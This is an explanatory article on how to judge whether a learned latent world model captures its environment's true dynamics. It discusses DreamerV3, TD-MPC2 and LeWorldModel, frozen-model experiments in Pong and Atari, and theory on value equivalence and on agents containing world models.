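# How to judge whether a learned world model captures the true dynamics of its environment

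## What a latent world model is and how an agent uses it

A latent world model is a neural network that compresses an agent's observations into an internal state and predicts how that state will change when the agent acts. Engineers have used predictive models to choose actions since the 1960s and 1970s, but they mostly wrote those models by hand, as equations or simulators (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026, *stable-worldmodel*). A world model learns its predictions from recorded data, often just camera images and the actions taken between them. An agent can then try out actions in the model instead of the real environment, which is useful when real trials are slow, costly or dangerous.

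The term "world model" is now used much more broadly than this. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a broad use from a narrow one. The broad use covers any network that generates future states of a scene, including video generators. In the narrow use, a world model has to predict what would happen if the agent took particular actions from the current state. Latent world models belong to the narrow use, and their predictions can be checked against what actually happens. Researchers nonetheless tend to judge them by how much reward the agent collects, which also depends on the agent's other parts.

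### The cart-pole

A small standard problem illustrates most of the vocabulary. A controller pushes a cart along a track to keep a pole hinged on top of it from falling. The environment consists of the cart, the pole, the track and the physics that governs them. Gymnasium, an open library of such problems, documents a common version on its *Cart Pole* page. The true state in this version is the four numbers that determine how the system will respond to the next push: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

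An action is what the controller does at one time step, here a push of fixed strength to the left or right. After each action, the environment returns a reward, a number that rates how well the task is going. In this version the reward is +1 for every step, and the episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. The return is the total reward over the episode, so a controller that lasts all 500 steps has a return of 500, and one that drops the pole at step 40 has a return of 40. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. A crude example is "push towards the side the pole is leaning to". Studies of world models often use a harder variant called swing-up, in which the pole starts hanging down and the controller has to swing it upright before balancing it.

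An observation is what the agent receives from its sensors. In Gymnasium's version, it contains all four state variables. A single camera picture leaves out the velocities. Suppose the picture shows the cart at the centre of the track and the pole leaning three degrees to the right. The pole may be falling, or it may be swinging back fast towards upright after an earlier push. Both situations produce the same picture, but they can require opposite pushes. A second picture taken a moment later distinguishes them, because the change in angle divided by the elapsed time gives the angular velocity.

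In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested how well world models encode velocity when given three frames or only one. They trained two kinds of world model on cart-pole images, froze them, and then trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict the velocities from each model's internal state. With three frames, the probe's error was 10–12% of the error of a control network trained on shuffled labels. With one frame, it rose to about 130%, worse than the control.

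### Encoder and latent dynamics

Write sₜ for the true state at step t, aₜ for the action and xₜ for the observation. In a deterministic environment the next state follows from the current state and the action, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), and the camera turns the state into an image, xₜ = g(sₜ). The model has access to neither T nor sₜ. It has to make do with images and actions, and it has two parts for doing so. The encoder h turns the history so far into a latent, a vector or set of tokens that stands for the current situation:

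zₜ = h(x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The latent dynamics f predict the next latent from the current one and an action:

ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ)

The hat marks a prediction. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model faithful when its latents keep the whole true state and change as that state does under the same actions.

LeWorldModel, one of the models described below, compresses a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels from 150,528 values to 192.

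To predict further ahead, the model takes its own prediction as the next input, ẑₜ₊₂ = f(ẑₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁), and so on. This sequence of predictions is called a rollout, and the number of steps it runs without a new observation is its horizon. Errors carry forward because each prediction is computed from the previous one.

Many models have extra parts that a rollout doesn't need. A decoder turns a latent back into an image, so a person can see what the model predicts. A reward head is a small network that predicts the reward from the latent.

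The later tests depend heavily on whether a latent was computed using the current observation. DreamerV3 makes this distinction explicit. It carries a memory vector from step to step and uses that memory alone to compute a probability distribution over the current latent, called the prior. When the new image arrives, the encoder combines it with the memory to produce a second distribution, the posterior. While the agent acts in the real environment, it uses posteriors, so each image corrects some of the prediction error. During a rollout, no images arrive, so only priors are available. LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2 have no such memory. Their encoders compute each latent from the most recent frames, without using the earlier prediction. In either design, a model can compute excellent latents from real images and still predict future latents poorly.

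### How the models learn

DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel all learn by comparing a predicted latent with the latent that the encoder computes from the real observation. If training used only this comparison, the encoder could output the same vector for every image, making the next latent perfectly predictable but leaving it with no information about the image. Researchers call this collapse. The three models differ mainly in what they add to prevent it, and this addition largely determines what information training encourages the latents to keep.

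*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, which is built around reconstruction. A decoder learns to rebuild the image from the latent and the memory, and two heads learn to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The dynamics loss moves the prior closer to the posterior by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The representation loss uses the same divergence but adjusts the encoder to make the latents easier to predict, and it has a tenth of the dynamics loss's weight. Both losses switch off when the divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), which stops training from making the latents more predictable by removing the information they carry.

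Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) left out the decoder in *TD-MPC2*. They argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and does not necessarily improve control, and they wanted a model that accurately predicts the outcomes of actions. Training runs the model forward over a short stretch of recorded experience and adds up three errors at each step, with later steps counting for less: the squared distance between the predicted latent and the encoded one, the error in the predicted reward, and the error in the predicted value. Value is the expected sum of future rewards, with distant rewards discounted. If two situations differ only in a detail that never affects reward, the model can give them the same latent without increasing the loss.

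LeWorldModel uses neither rewards nor a decoder. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train it on recorded images and actions with a loss of two terms:

loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The left-hand term is the prediction error. SIGReg penalises a batch of latents Z for departing from an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in all directions, so a batch of identical latents incurs a large penalty. It projects the latents onto 1,024 random directions and tests how close each projection is to a normal distribution. The weight λ is 0.1 by default. The recorded behaviour can be poor as long as it covers the environment's dynamics. The Gaussian requirement may hurt planning in very simple worlds. LeWorldModel planned less well than its rivals in a two-room navigation task, the easiest of the four tasks Maes and colleagues tried. They suspect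 that latents from a world with so few degrees of freedom cannot easily match a high-dimensional Gaussian.

Several other models appear in the tests. DIAMOND (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024, *Diffusion for World Modeling*) generates the next image directly, so it is not strictly a latent world model. It starts from noise and removes it in steps, with past images and actions as input. IRIS (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022, *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*) turns each image into a short string of discrete tokens and uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the tokens of the next image. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes three more models. Simulus also predicts image tokens, while STORM and TWISTER keep Dreamer's style of latent but replace the recurrent network with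 a transformer. The five models compared in that paper range from 10.3 million parameters (DIAMOND) to 223.1 million (DreamerV3).

### Planning inside the model

An agent can use its model when deciding what to do. The usual method is model-predictive control, in which the agent uses the model to optimise a sequence of actions over a limited horizon, carries out the start of the sequence, observes the result, and plans again.

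With the cart-pole's two actions and a horizon of five, there are 32 action sequences, and a computer could try them all. At a horizon of 30 there are more than a billion, so planners try only a sample. The cross-entropy method, which LeWorldModel uses, draws a batch of random action sequences, rolls each one out from the current latent, scores the results and keeps the best ones. It then draws a new batch from a distribution fitted to those, and repeats. TD-MPC2 uses a similar method that weights the sequences by their scores.

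The score depends on what the model has learned to predict. TD-MPC2 adds up the predicted rewards along the rollout, then adds the predicted value of the last latent, which estimates the rewards beyond the horizon. LeWorldModel does not predict rewards, so the user supplies an image of the goal. The encoder turns the image into a latent, and the planner searches for actions whose final predicted latent is as close as possible to the goal latent.

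TD-MPC2 carries out only the first action of the chosen plan before it plans again, while LeWorldModel carries out the first few. Maes and colleagues explain that prediction errors accumulate as the horizon grows and can spoil the plan, and that starting again from a new observation clears them. Because of this replanning, the agent may do well even if the last predictions in every rollout are wrong.

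### Training a policy in imagination

Alternatively, the agent can use the model to train its policy. The policy is then a neural network that learns from rollouts, which the literature calls imagined trajectories. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what happens, the world model trains on the stored data, and the policy trains on rollouts from the updated model. The agent then uses the improved policy to collect more data, and the cycle repeats. Lu and colleagues call such agents Dyna-style, after an architecture that Richard Sutton proposed in 1990.

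In DreamerV3, each imagined rollout starts from the latent of a stored real observation and runs for 16 steps. An actor network chooses the actions, and a critic network estimates the expected return beyond the sixteenth step. Both networks learn from latents alone, whereas in DIAMOND and IRIS the policy learns from generated images. In the real environment, DreamerV3's actor picks actions without lookahead, and the world model only supplies the current latent.

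The loop keeps retraining the model on the situations the current policy gets into, so the model may never have to be right about much else, and Lu and colleagues found that strong agents can contain weak models. An agent trained without the loop has less room for a weak model, because no new experience corrects the model while the policy is learning. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, September 2025) presented one such agent, Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft purely from offline data.

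### Open loop and closed loop

A tester can run a model forward in two ways, which differ in where the actions come from. In an open-loop test, the tester gives the model the first few observations from a recorded episode, then feeds it the recorded actions. The tester can then compare each prediction with the observation that actually followed. Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 this way, giving it 5 images and having it predict 45 frames. Micheli and colleagues gave IRIS two real frames of the video game Pong and the recorded actions that followed, and the model reproduced the ball's path, the paddles' movements and the change on the scoreboard.

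In a closed-loop test a policy chooses each action from what the model has just predicted. Lu and colleagues connected a separately trained Pong player to each of their five models in this way and let it play for up to 512 steps. No recording exists to compare the result with, because nobody ever played that game. (Control engineers use the same words differently. For them a controller is closed-loop if it reacts to fresh measurements of the real system, and in that sense TD-MPC2's planner is closed-loop too.)

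Yu and colleagues observe that many world models look strong in open loop and degrade sharply in closed loop. In Pong, for example, a model might put the ball in the wrong place. In open loop, the actions were recorded in advance, so the error doesn't change them. In closed loop, the policy moves its paddle to meet the misplaced ball, and the rollout becomes a rally unlike anything in the training data.

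## Why a high return does not show that the model is accurate

The return depends on all of the agent's parts: the encoder, the latent dynamics, the reward head, the planner or policy, and the loop that collects new data. If one part makes up for the errors of another, the return stays high and nobody notices the errors. One way to check the model is to take it out of the agent and see whether a new policy can learn from it alone.

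### Retraining a policy inside a frozen model

Lu and colleagues ran this check in Atari Pong, where the agent moves a paddle against a computer-controlled opponent. A player scores a point when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 wins, so the return ranges from −21 to 21. The researchers trained their five agents until each played about as well as its published version, or better. They then froze each agent's final world model and trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside it, using that agent's own learning procedure. If the frozen model had been an accurate copy of Pong, the same procedure should have produced another good player.

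The table gives the average return over 20 real games, with the standard deviation between games.

| Agent | Original agent | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 ± 3.3 | −20.9 ± 0.3 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 ± 2.4 | −9.6 ± 12.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 ± 1.3 | −13.3 ± 7.8 |
| Simulus | 20.8 ± 0.6 | −11.6 ± 8.3 |
| STORM | 18.7 ± 1.6 | −21.0 ± 0.0 |

A random player averages −20.7, so the policies trained in DreamerV3's and STORM's models were no better than random. DreamerV3 has the smallest drop only because its original agent was already losing. DIAMOND's new policy was erratic. It averaged −9.6, with a spread so wide that it must have won at least one of its 20 games. The frozen models also made visible mistakes, such as losing the ball.

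Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 26 games of Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent 100,000 actions in each real game, or about two hours of play. They left out DIAMOND, which would have needed about 17 days of computing per game. The new policy scored lower than the original agent in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 for TWISTER, 22 for Simulus and all 26 for STORM.

These counts treat large and small gaps alike. Simulus fell from 8,220 points to 0 in Kangaroo, but only from 31.6 to 30.8 in Freeway. In Crazy Climber, TWISTER's new policy averaged 81,410 points against the original's 87,665, but scores in single games varied by more than 30,000. STORM's new policies scored 0 in 13 games, including Crazy Climber. A random player averages 10,780 there, so training in the frozen model seems to have been worse for that policy than no training.

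Each agent had only one training seed. The 20 evaluation games measure how much a finished policy's score varies from game to game, but not how much it would vary if training were repeated. The figure for any single game is therefore unreliable, especially where the gap is small. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance, since the new policy did worse in 93 of the 104 comparisons, tied in four and did better in seven.

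### How an inaccurate model can serve a good agent

Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may act mainly as a "local data augmentor", supplying extra practice close to what the policy already does. Suppose a Pong model wrongly predicts that the opponent always misses a ball struck with the edge of the paddle. The policy trains on imagined rallies and starts to favour edge shots. When it tries them in real play, the opponent returns the ball, and the error shrinks once the model trains on those rallies. Errors about situations that the policy avoids can remain, because they don't affect the score. A new policy trained in the frozen model may well reach those situations, and no new data will arrive to correct the predictions.

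In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how a learned model's accuracy varies with how likely the agent is to choose the actions being evaluated. MuZero is a game-playing agent whose model predicts rewards, values and the agent's own choice of actions, but does not have to predict images. The researchers compared the model's predicted total reward with the true total for every possible sequence of eight actions in cart-pole, and of four in the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. The error was larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose.

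They also saved each agent at several stages of training and used the model from each stage to evaluate the policies from all the others. Every model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In cart-pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies, so the agent could not have reached a good policy using an early model alone. It improved because it kept retraining the model as its policy changed.

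If narrow data are part of the problem, a model trained on broader data should do better when frozen. Kim (2026) offers some evidence for this in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*. Kim trained transformer world models on fixed recordings of the same 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps per game. An expert policy produced the recordings while taking some of its actions at random. The share of random actions fell from nearly 100% at the start to 40% after 1,000 steps and 20% after 10,000, so the recordings covered both skilled play and recovery from mistakes.

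New policies trained entirely inside Kim's frozen models reached a median score of 0.770, where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1. They beat the expert in Amidar, Gopher and Seaquest. So a frozen Atari model can be good enough to learn from. The comparison with Lu and colleagues is rough, because the models and learning procedures differ, and Kim's expert had trained for about 100 million steps in each real game before making the recordings.

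Replanning also protects an agent from its model's errors. A planner that carries out only the first action of each plan needs the model to rank the possible first actions correctly, which is easier than predicting their results. Suppose the cart-pole model predicts that the pole will lean 1 degree after ten steps if the planner pushes right, and 9 degrees if it pushes left, when the true figures are 4 and 15. Both predictions are much too low, but the planner still correctly chooses to push right.

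This protection has limits. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a cart-pole planner the exact physics but added noise to the encoder. The return could stay high even when latents predicted 30 steps ahead no longer matched the later observations. When they added the noise to the dynamics instead, the return fell as the predictions got worse.

The policy and value networks can also hold information that the latent dynamics lack. DreamerV3's actor chooses real actions without looking ahead, so it can play well even if a model rollout from the same position would be inaccurate. In agents that plan, the policy network can steer the planner away from action sequences that the model predicts badly. MuZero, for example, plans with a tree search, and its policy network suggests which action sequences to try.

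He and colleagues replaced the policy network's suggestions with uniform ones, which weighted every action equally, and switched off the value network so that the result would depend on the model. Search in the learned model then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In cart-pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search in the true environment. When they restored the suggestions, planning in the learned model beat the policy network alone in cart-pole and Lunar Lander, though by less than planning in the true environment did. It never beat the policy network in Breakout. They conclude that the policy network directs the search to actions for which the model is more accurate. They also cite earlier work by Hamrick and colleagues, who found that in most domains planning at test time improved little on MuZero's policy network alone.

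### Freezing the model partway through training

Lu and colleagues tested whether agents depend on constant refitting of the world model. If they do, freezing the model during training should lower the final score, and freezing it earlier should lower it more. They trained each Pong agent for one and a half times the normal period. In separate runs, they stopped updating the world model after 50%, 75% or 100% of the normal period, or never. In every run, the agent kept playing the real game, storing data and improving its policy.

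| World model frozen | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| At 50% | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |
| At 75% | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| At 100% | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

DreamerV3 fits the first half of the prediction best. The original agent had reached −5.5 by the end of normal training, so further practice in a frozen model seems to have destroyed skill the policy already had. DIAMOND also did worse with a frozen model, but later freezes did more damage, the reverse of the prediction. TWISTER lost little from the earliest freeze and more from the later ones. Simulus finished higher with a frozen model than without one. STORM's final scores do follow the predicted order, although Lu and colleagues describe its behaviour as non-monotonic. They conclude that continual updating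 explains part of the gap between agent and model. Even this limited conclusion is tentative, because there is only one final score per condition and no measure of spread.

In one experiment, the Simulus and STORM policies still scored 18.9 and 20.0 after practising in models frozen at the end of normal training. In the other, new policies trained from scratch in models at the same stage scored −11.6 and −21.0. These models were apparently good enough to maintain a skilled policy but not to produce one. That fits the idea that the models are accurate mainly near the current policy, but not the idea that they need constant refitting. The skilled policies may also have been robust enough to withstand some bad practice.

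### When a low return is not the model's fault

A low return does not show that the model is inaccurate, either. An agent can fail even with a perfect model if its planner's horizon is too short. In the swing-up version of cart-pole, for example, the controller has to push the cart back and forth for many steps before the pole comes near upright, so over a short horizon good and bad plans look equally useless. LeWorldModel may have had this problem. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that its latent predictions from cart-pole images were still 96.7% consistent with later observations after ten steps, but its return was only 151, compared with 757 for a version that received the true state as input. They point out that swinging the pole up requires coordinated actions over more than 30 steps, so accuracy over a shorter stretch is not enough.

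A policy may also score poorly because the predicted rewards are wrong. Kim trained a separate network to predict rewards, and policies tended to score higher in games where that network was more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.414). Kim concludes that when a policy fell short, the cause was often the reward signal rather than the dynamics. However, the correlation is modest, and games whose rewards are hard to predict may also have dynamics that are hard to predict.

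Poor exploration can produce a low return even when the model is accurate. In Freeway, the player has to cross several lanes of traffic before receiving any reward. The DreamerV3 and TWISTER agents trained by Lu and colleagues scored 0, and so did new policies trained in those agents' frozen models. The published TWISTER agent scored 32. A return of 0 doesn't show whether the model predicts the traffic badly or the agent has never reached the other side.

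The retraining test has the same weakness because it also judges a model by a policy's return. Lu and colleagues also trained policies in the five frozen Pong models with a single learning procedure, which saw only the generated images. DIAMOND's score fell from −9.6 to −19.7, while TWISTER's rose from −13.3 to −8.4 and Simulus's from −11.6 to −9.3. DreamerV3 and STORM stayed at about −21. The models were the same in both tests, so the differences came from the learning procedures. Every policy still lost heavily, which supports the general finding, but the size of a drop depends on both the model and the learning procedure.

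### Do capable agents have to contain an accurate model?

A serious theoretical objection to separating return from accuracy is that an agent that succeeds at enough different tasks may have to contain an accurate model, because it could not succeed at all of them without one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*.

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach this state, then take that action", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's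 chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any policy could have, where δ is called the failure rate.

Under these assumptions, anyone who can watch the agent's choices can recover an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent that performs optimally on goals of depth up to 51 determines the probability to within 0.1. With a failure rate of 50%, the error bound rises only to 0.14. But for a transition with probability 0.01, the bound for the optimal agent is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so a competent agent may have learned very little about rare events.

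A tester can recover an agent's world model by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, suppose a robot on an icy path slips with an unknown probability at each step. The tester tells it either to raise its left arm and then slip at most k times in the next 20 steps, or to raise its right arm and then slip more than k times. A competent robot raises the arm that goes with the more likely outcome. The tester repeats this with different values of k. If the slip probability is 0.3, the robot switches from the right arm to the left at k = 6, and the tester recovers the probability by dividing 6 by 20.

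The theorem does not extend to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal that concerns only the next step even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents violated the theorem's competence assumption because they failed completely at some goals of every depth. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

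*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem by removing two assumptions, that the agent acts deterministically and that it sees the full state. The theorem still holds, with a somewhat weaker bound, provided the failure rate is below one half. This matters for agents that learn from camera images, which often cannot see the full state. The goals must still refer to true states, because an agent whose goals refer only to its observations need not know the underlying world. If all states look the same, for example, it can learn nothing about them from its observations. The proof also relies on goals with no deadline, which an agent can achieve by moving at random for long enough after its first choice. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if time mattered.

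Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, recover a model from an agent's Q-values instead of its choices. A Q-value is the total future reward that the agent expects, with distant rewards discounted, if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s′, g) + γ V(s′, g) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, g is the goal, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and V is the value of the next state. Normally an agent learns Q from experience of the environment. Letcher and colleagues hold Q fixed and search for the transition probabilities P that fit it best, a method they call P-learning.

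One goal may not be enough to determine P. In a maze with a single exit, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the exit, so the Q-values show whether a move brings the agent closer, but not which of several equally distant squares it leads to. Each goal adds one equation for every state and action, and the equation has as many unknowns as there are states. With random transitions, the agent therefore generally needs as many independent goals as states. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, a single goal is enough if no two next states give the same value in the square brackets. Almost any reward function meets this condition, but the one in the single-exit maze does not. For environments with continuous states, most of the guarantees need goals spread across the whole state space.

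P-learning worked much better than these guarantees ensure. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to control Reacher, a two-jointed arm, with only four goals, all fingertip positions. The agents' Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model's error was 0.00012. Policies trained inside that model came close to optimal on new goals, including target velocities. When the researchers varied the network size, agents with higher returns also contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error.

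That correlation comes from one task and one training method, with only the size of the network changing. Results in MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, are a reason for some caution about what P-learning recovers. One agent trained on position goals and another on velocity goals, and their recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with different aims can encode similar models, but the shared error could also come from the extraction method or the agents' shared network design. The study did not cover partially observed environments or agents without Q-values.

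### The implicit model and the explicit one

These results do not make return a valid test of a latent world model. The agents in the Pong experiment each had one task with sparse rewards, so nobody had shown that they were competent across the wide range of goals that Richens and colleagues assume. Even for agents with that competence, the theorem concerns a model implicit in their behaviour. Letcher and colleagues likewise recover a model implicit in the Q-values. Testing a latent world model means testing its explicit latent dynamics f, which could be wrong even if the agent's policy reflects the true dynamics in detail.

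Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. If a capable agent must hold accurate information about its environment, as their theorem implies, and f is inaccurate, then the information must be elsewhere, such as in the policy or value network. This makes that explanation of the Pong results more plausible. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest the same explanation for agents that earn high returns despite poor latent rollouts.

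The difference matters when someone wants to use the explicit model for something new, such as planning a different task or checking in simulation whether a plan is safe. Accurate information in the old policy network doesn't help with either unless someone can extract it, and the extraction methods have so far worked only in small environments.

How strongly a high return suggests an accurate model also depends on the agent's design. LeWorldModel has no learned policy or value network, so its planner has to rely on the explicit dynamics. A high return is therefore better evidence that those dynamics are accurate than it would be for DreamerV3. Success at many different goals would be even better evidence, although replanning could still hide errors in predictions further ahead.

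## Deciding what the model has to get right

Before checking a world model directly, a tester has to decide what counts as an error. A cart-pole model might predict the cart and the pole perfectly but get the shadow on the wall wrong. An engineer who only wants to balance the pole will not mind, but someone who hopes to reuse the model for other tasks might. Researchers have proposed a strict standard and a weaker one, and some models pass only the weaker one.

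### Faithful models

The strict standard comes from Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider. Let r be the map from true states to latents, so that r(s) is the latent the encoder produces when the environment is in state s. As before, T stands for the true dynamics and f for the latent dynamics. A model is faithful if it meets two conditions:

f(r(s), a) = r(T(s, a)) for every state s and action a

r(s) ≠ r(s′) whenever s ≠ s′

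The first condition, dynamics equivariance, requires two ways of computing the next latent to give the same result. One is to encode the current state and use the model to predict the next latent, given an action. The other is to take that action in the real environment and encode the resulting state. If the two agree for every state and action, rollouts of any length are also correct, because each prediction is exactly the latent of the next real state.

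The second condition, state sufficiency, requires r to be one-to-one. Two different states never share a latent, so the encoder loses no information about the state.

A model can meet the first condition and still be useless. If the encoder has collapsed to one constant vector and the latent dynamics return that vector, the two routes always agree. A model can also meet only the second condition, for example if the latent contains the exact position, angle and velocities of the cart-pole but the latent dynamics predict that nothing ever changes. The noisy-dynamics experiment by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider was a milder case, in which probes recovered the state perfectly at every noise level although the predictions were wrong.

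Losing information can also break the first condition. For example, an encoder that sees only one image gives the same latent to a falling pole and a pole swinging back through the same angle. After the same push, the two poles have different latents, but f can return only one of them. An encoder can merge two states without breaking the first condition only if every action leads them to states that it also merges.

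The definition assumes a deterministic environment and requires exact equality in every state. A trained network is unlikely to achieve that, so testers measure how far a model falls short on a sample of states. The definition also assumes that the latent depends only on the current state. DreamerV3's latents depend on its memory, so it could represent the same state differently after different histories, and the definition as written does not cover that case.

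### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model only has to be right for the calculations an agent will perform with it. For many planners the basic calculation is the Bellman update, which looks one step ahead:

(B v)(s) = the average of R(s, a) + γ v(s′)

Here R is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and v assigns each state a number, usually an estimate of its value. The update averages over the actions a that a policy π might choose and the states s′ that might follow. Repeating the update makes any starting v converge to the true value function of π.

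A Bellman update can use a model's predicted rewards and next states instead of the real ones. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if both versions of the update give the same result for every policy in Π and every function in V. Adding policies or functions can rule out models but cannot make new ones qualify. Grimm and colleagues prove that only the true model remains when Π and V include all policies and all functions.

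*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) refines this definition by dropping the set V and requiring only that each policy in Π have the same value function in the model as in the environment. Several different models can meet this requirement even when Π contains every policy. A policy that is optimal in any of these models is also optimal in the environment, so they are all good enough for planning. Correct values for every deterministic policy are enough to guarantee this.

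These models can still contain false dynamics. The researchers trained one on Four Rooms, a grid world in which an agent walks between connected rooms. In the model, the agent often moved diagonally, which the real grid does not allow. The errors balanced out, so every policy had the right value.

### A cart beside a lamp

A small example shows how the two standards can conflict. A cart sits on a track of three squares, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with a lamp switch at the left end. Each push moves the cart one square left or right, except at the ends of the track. Pushing right on square 3 has no effect, and pushing left on square 1 hits the switch, which toggles the lamp. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step that begins with the cart on square 3 and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.9. There are six true states, because the lamp can be on or off for each of the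 cart's three positions.

Now take a model whose latent contains only the cart's square and whose dynamics predict that square perfectly. The table gives the values it assigns to two simple policies.

| Cart's square | Value if the agent always pushes right | Value if it always pushes left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 |

These values are correct whether the lamp is on or off. The same holds for every policy that ignores the lamp, so the model is value equivalent for all those policies and their value functions. It also meets the first condition for faithfulness, and its predicted latents would match the later ones perfectly. But it fails the second condition because "square 2, lamp on" and "square 2, lamp off" share a latent.

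Suppose the goal is now to have the lamp on after three steps, starting from square 3. If the lamp is off, the agent must push left three times. If the lamp is already on, those three pushes would turn it off, but any other plan works. The latent is the same in both cases, so a planner that relies on it chooses actions the same way and cannot be right in both. Training a new reward head would not help, because the latent contains no information about the lamp.

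A tester could have excluded this model by adding to V a function that equals 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, because the model cannot reproduce that function's Bellman update. Adding a policy that pushes right when the lamp is on and left when it is off would also exclude the model, since that policy's value depends on the lamp. Value equivalence therefore protects against failure on a future task only if the tester's policies and functions reflect what that task will require.

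### When merging states is harmless

An agent can still plan perfectly for the original reward using the model without the lamp. Work on state abstraction, which studies when an agent can treat different states as one, explains why. The later guarantee from 2021 does not explain it, because it requires correct values for policies that respond to the lamp.

*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) calls two states bisimilar if they have the same expected reward and the same distribution over next states, with bisimilar states counted as one. In the paper's example, an abstraction of a room with dishes can keep where the dishes are and how dirty they are but leave out the wallpaper. On the track, the lamp-on and lamp-off versions of a square are bisimilar. Each push earns the same reward and moves the cart the same way whether the lamp is on or off,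 so merging the two versions loses nothing that matters for that reward.

Other abstractions merge more states. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one type that merges states whenever their Q-values are equal, even if their transitions differ. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes a hierarchy that Li and colleagues set out in 2006, with bisimulation as the finest abstraction and merging by optimal action as the coarsest. Pushing right is optimal everywhere on the track, so the coarsest abstraction merges all six states into one. An agent could act optimally using that single latent but could not use it to predict where the cart will be.

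Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's first condition resembles what such frameworks require of transitions. Their definition leaves out reward and allows no merging, because they want a model that can serve any task defined on the state.

### How additional goals narrow the difference

The Four Rooms result shows that correct values for every policy do not always determine the dynamics. Letcher and colleagues similarly prove that in some environments with four or more states, exact Q-values for a single reward do not determine the dynamics, even if they cover every policy and every discount factor. Adding Q-values for other goals can be enough to determine them.

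In their experiments on Four Rooms, one goal was enough to recover the dynamics almost perfectly when moves were deterministic. They used four goals when wind sometimes displaced the agent, and 20 when it could teleport. They also prove that fewer goals are needed when each action has few possible outcomes. If an action can lead to at most N known states, N − 1 goals are generally enough.

So a tester who requires correct values for many different goals is requiring something close to the true dynamics, provided the goals depend on the right variables. In the lamp example, an agent could learn the optimal values for a thousand goals about the cart's position, and those values would contain no information about the lamp.

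### How well MuZero meets the weaker standard

MuZero, the game-playing agent, is a good test of value equivalence because its training objective is close to it. The loss covers predicted rewards, values and action choices, but does not require a predicted latent to match a later observation.

In the 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues analysed a simplified version of this loss. They proved that, under a smoothness assumption, reducing the loss also reduces an upper bound on the value error, but only for the agent's current policy. Their guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for all deterministic policies. To cover more policies, they stored past ones with their estimated value functions and added them to the loss. This improved the median score across 57 Atari games by what they call a small but significant amount.

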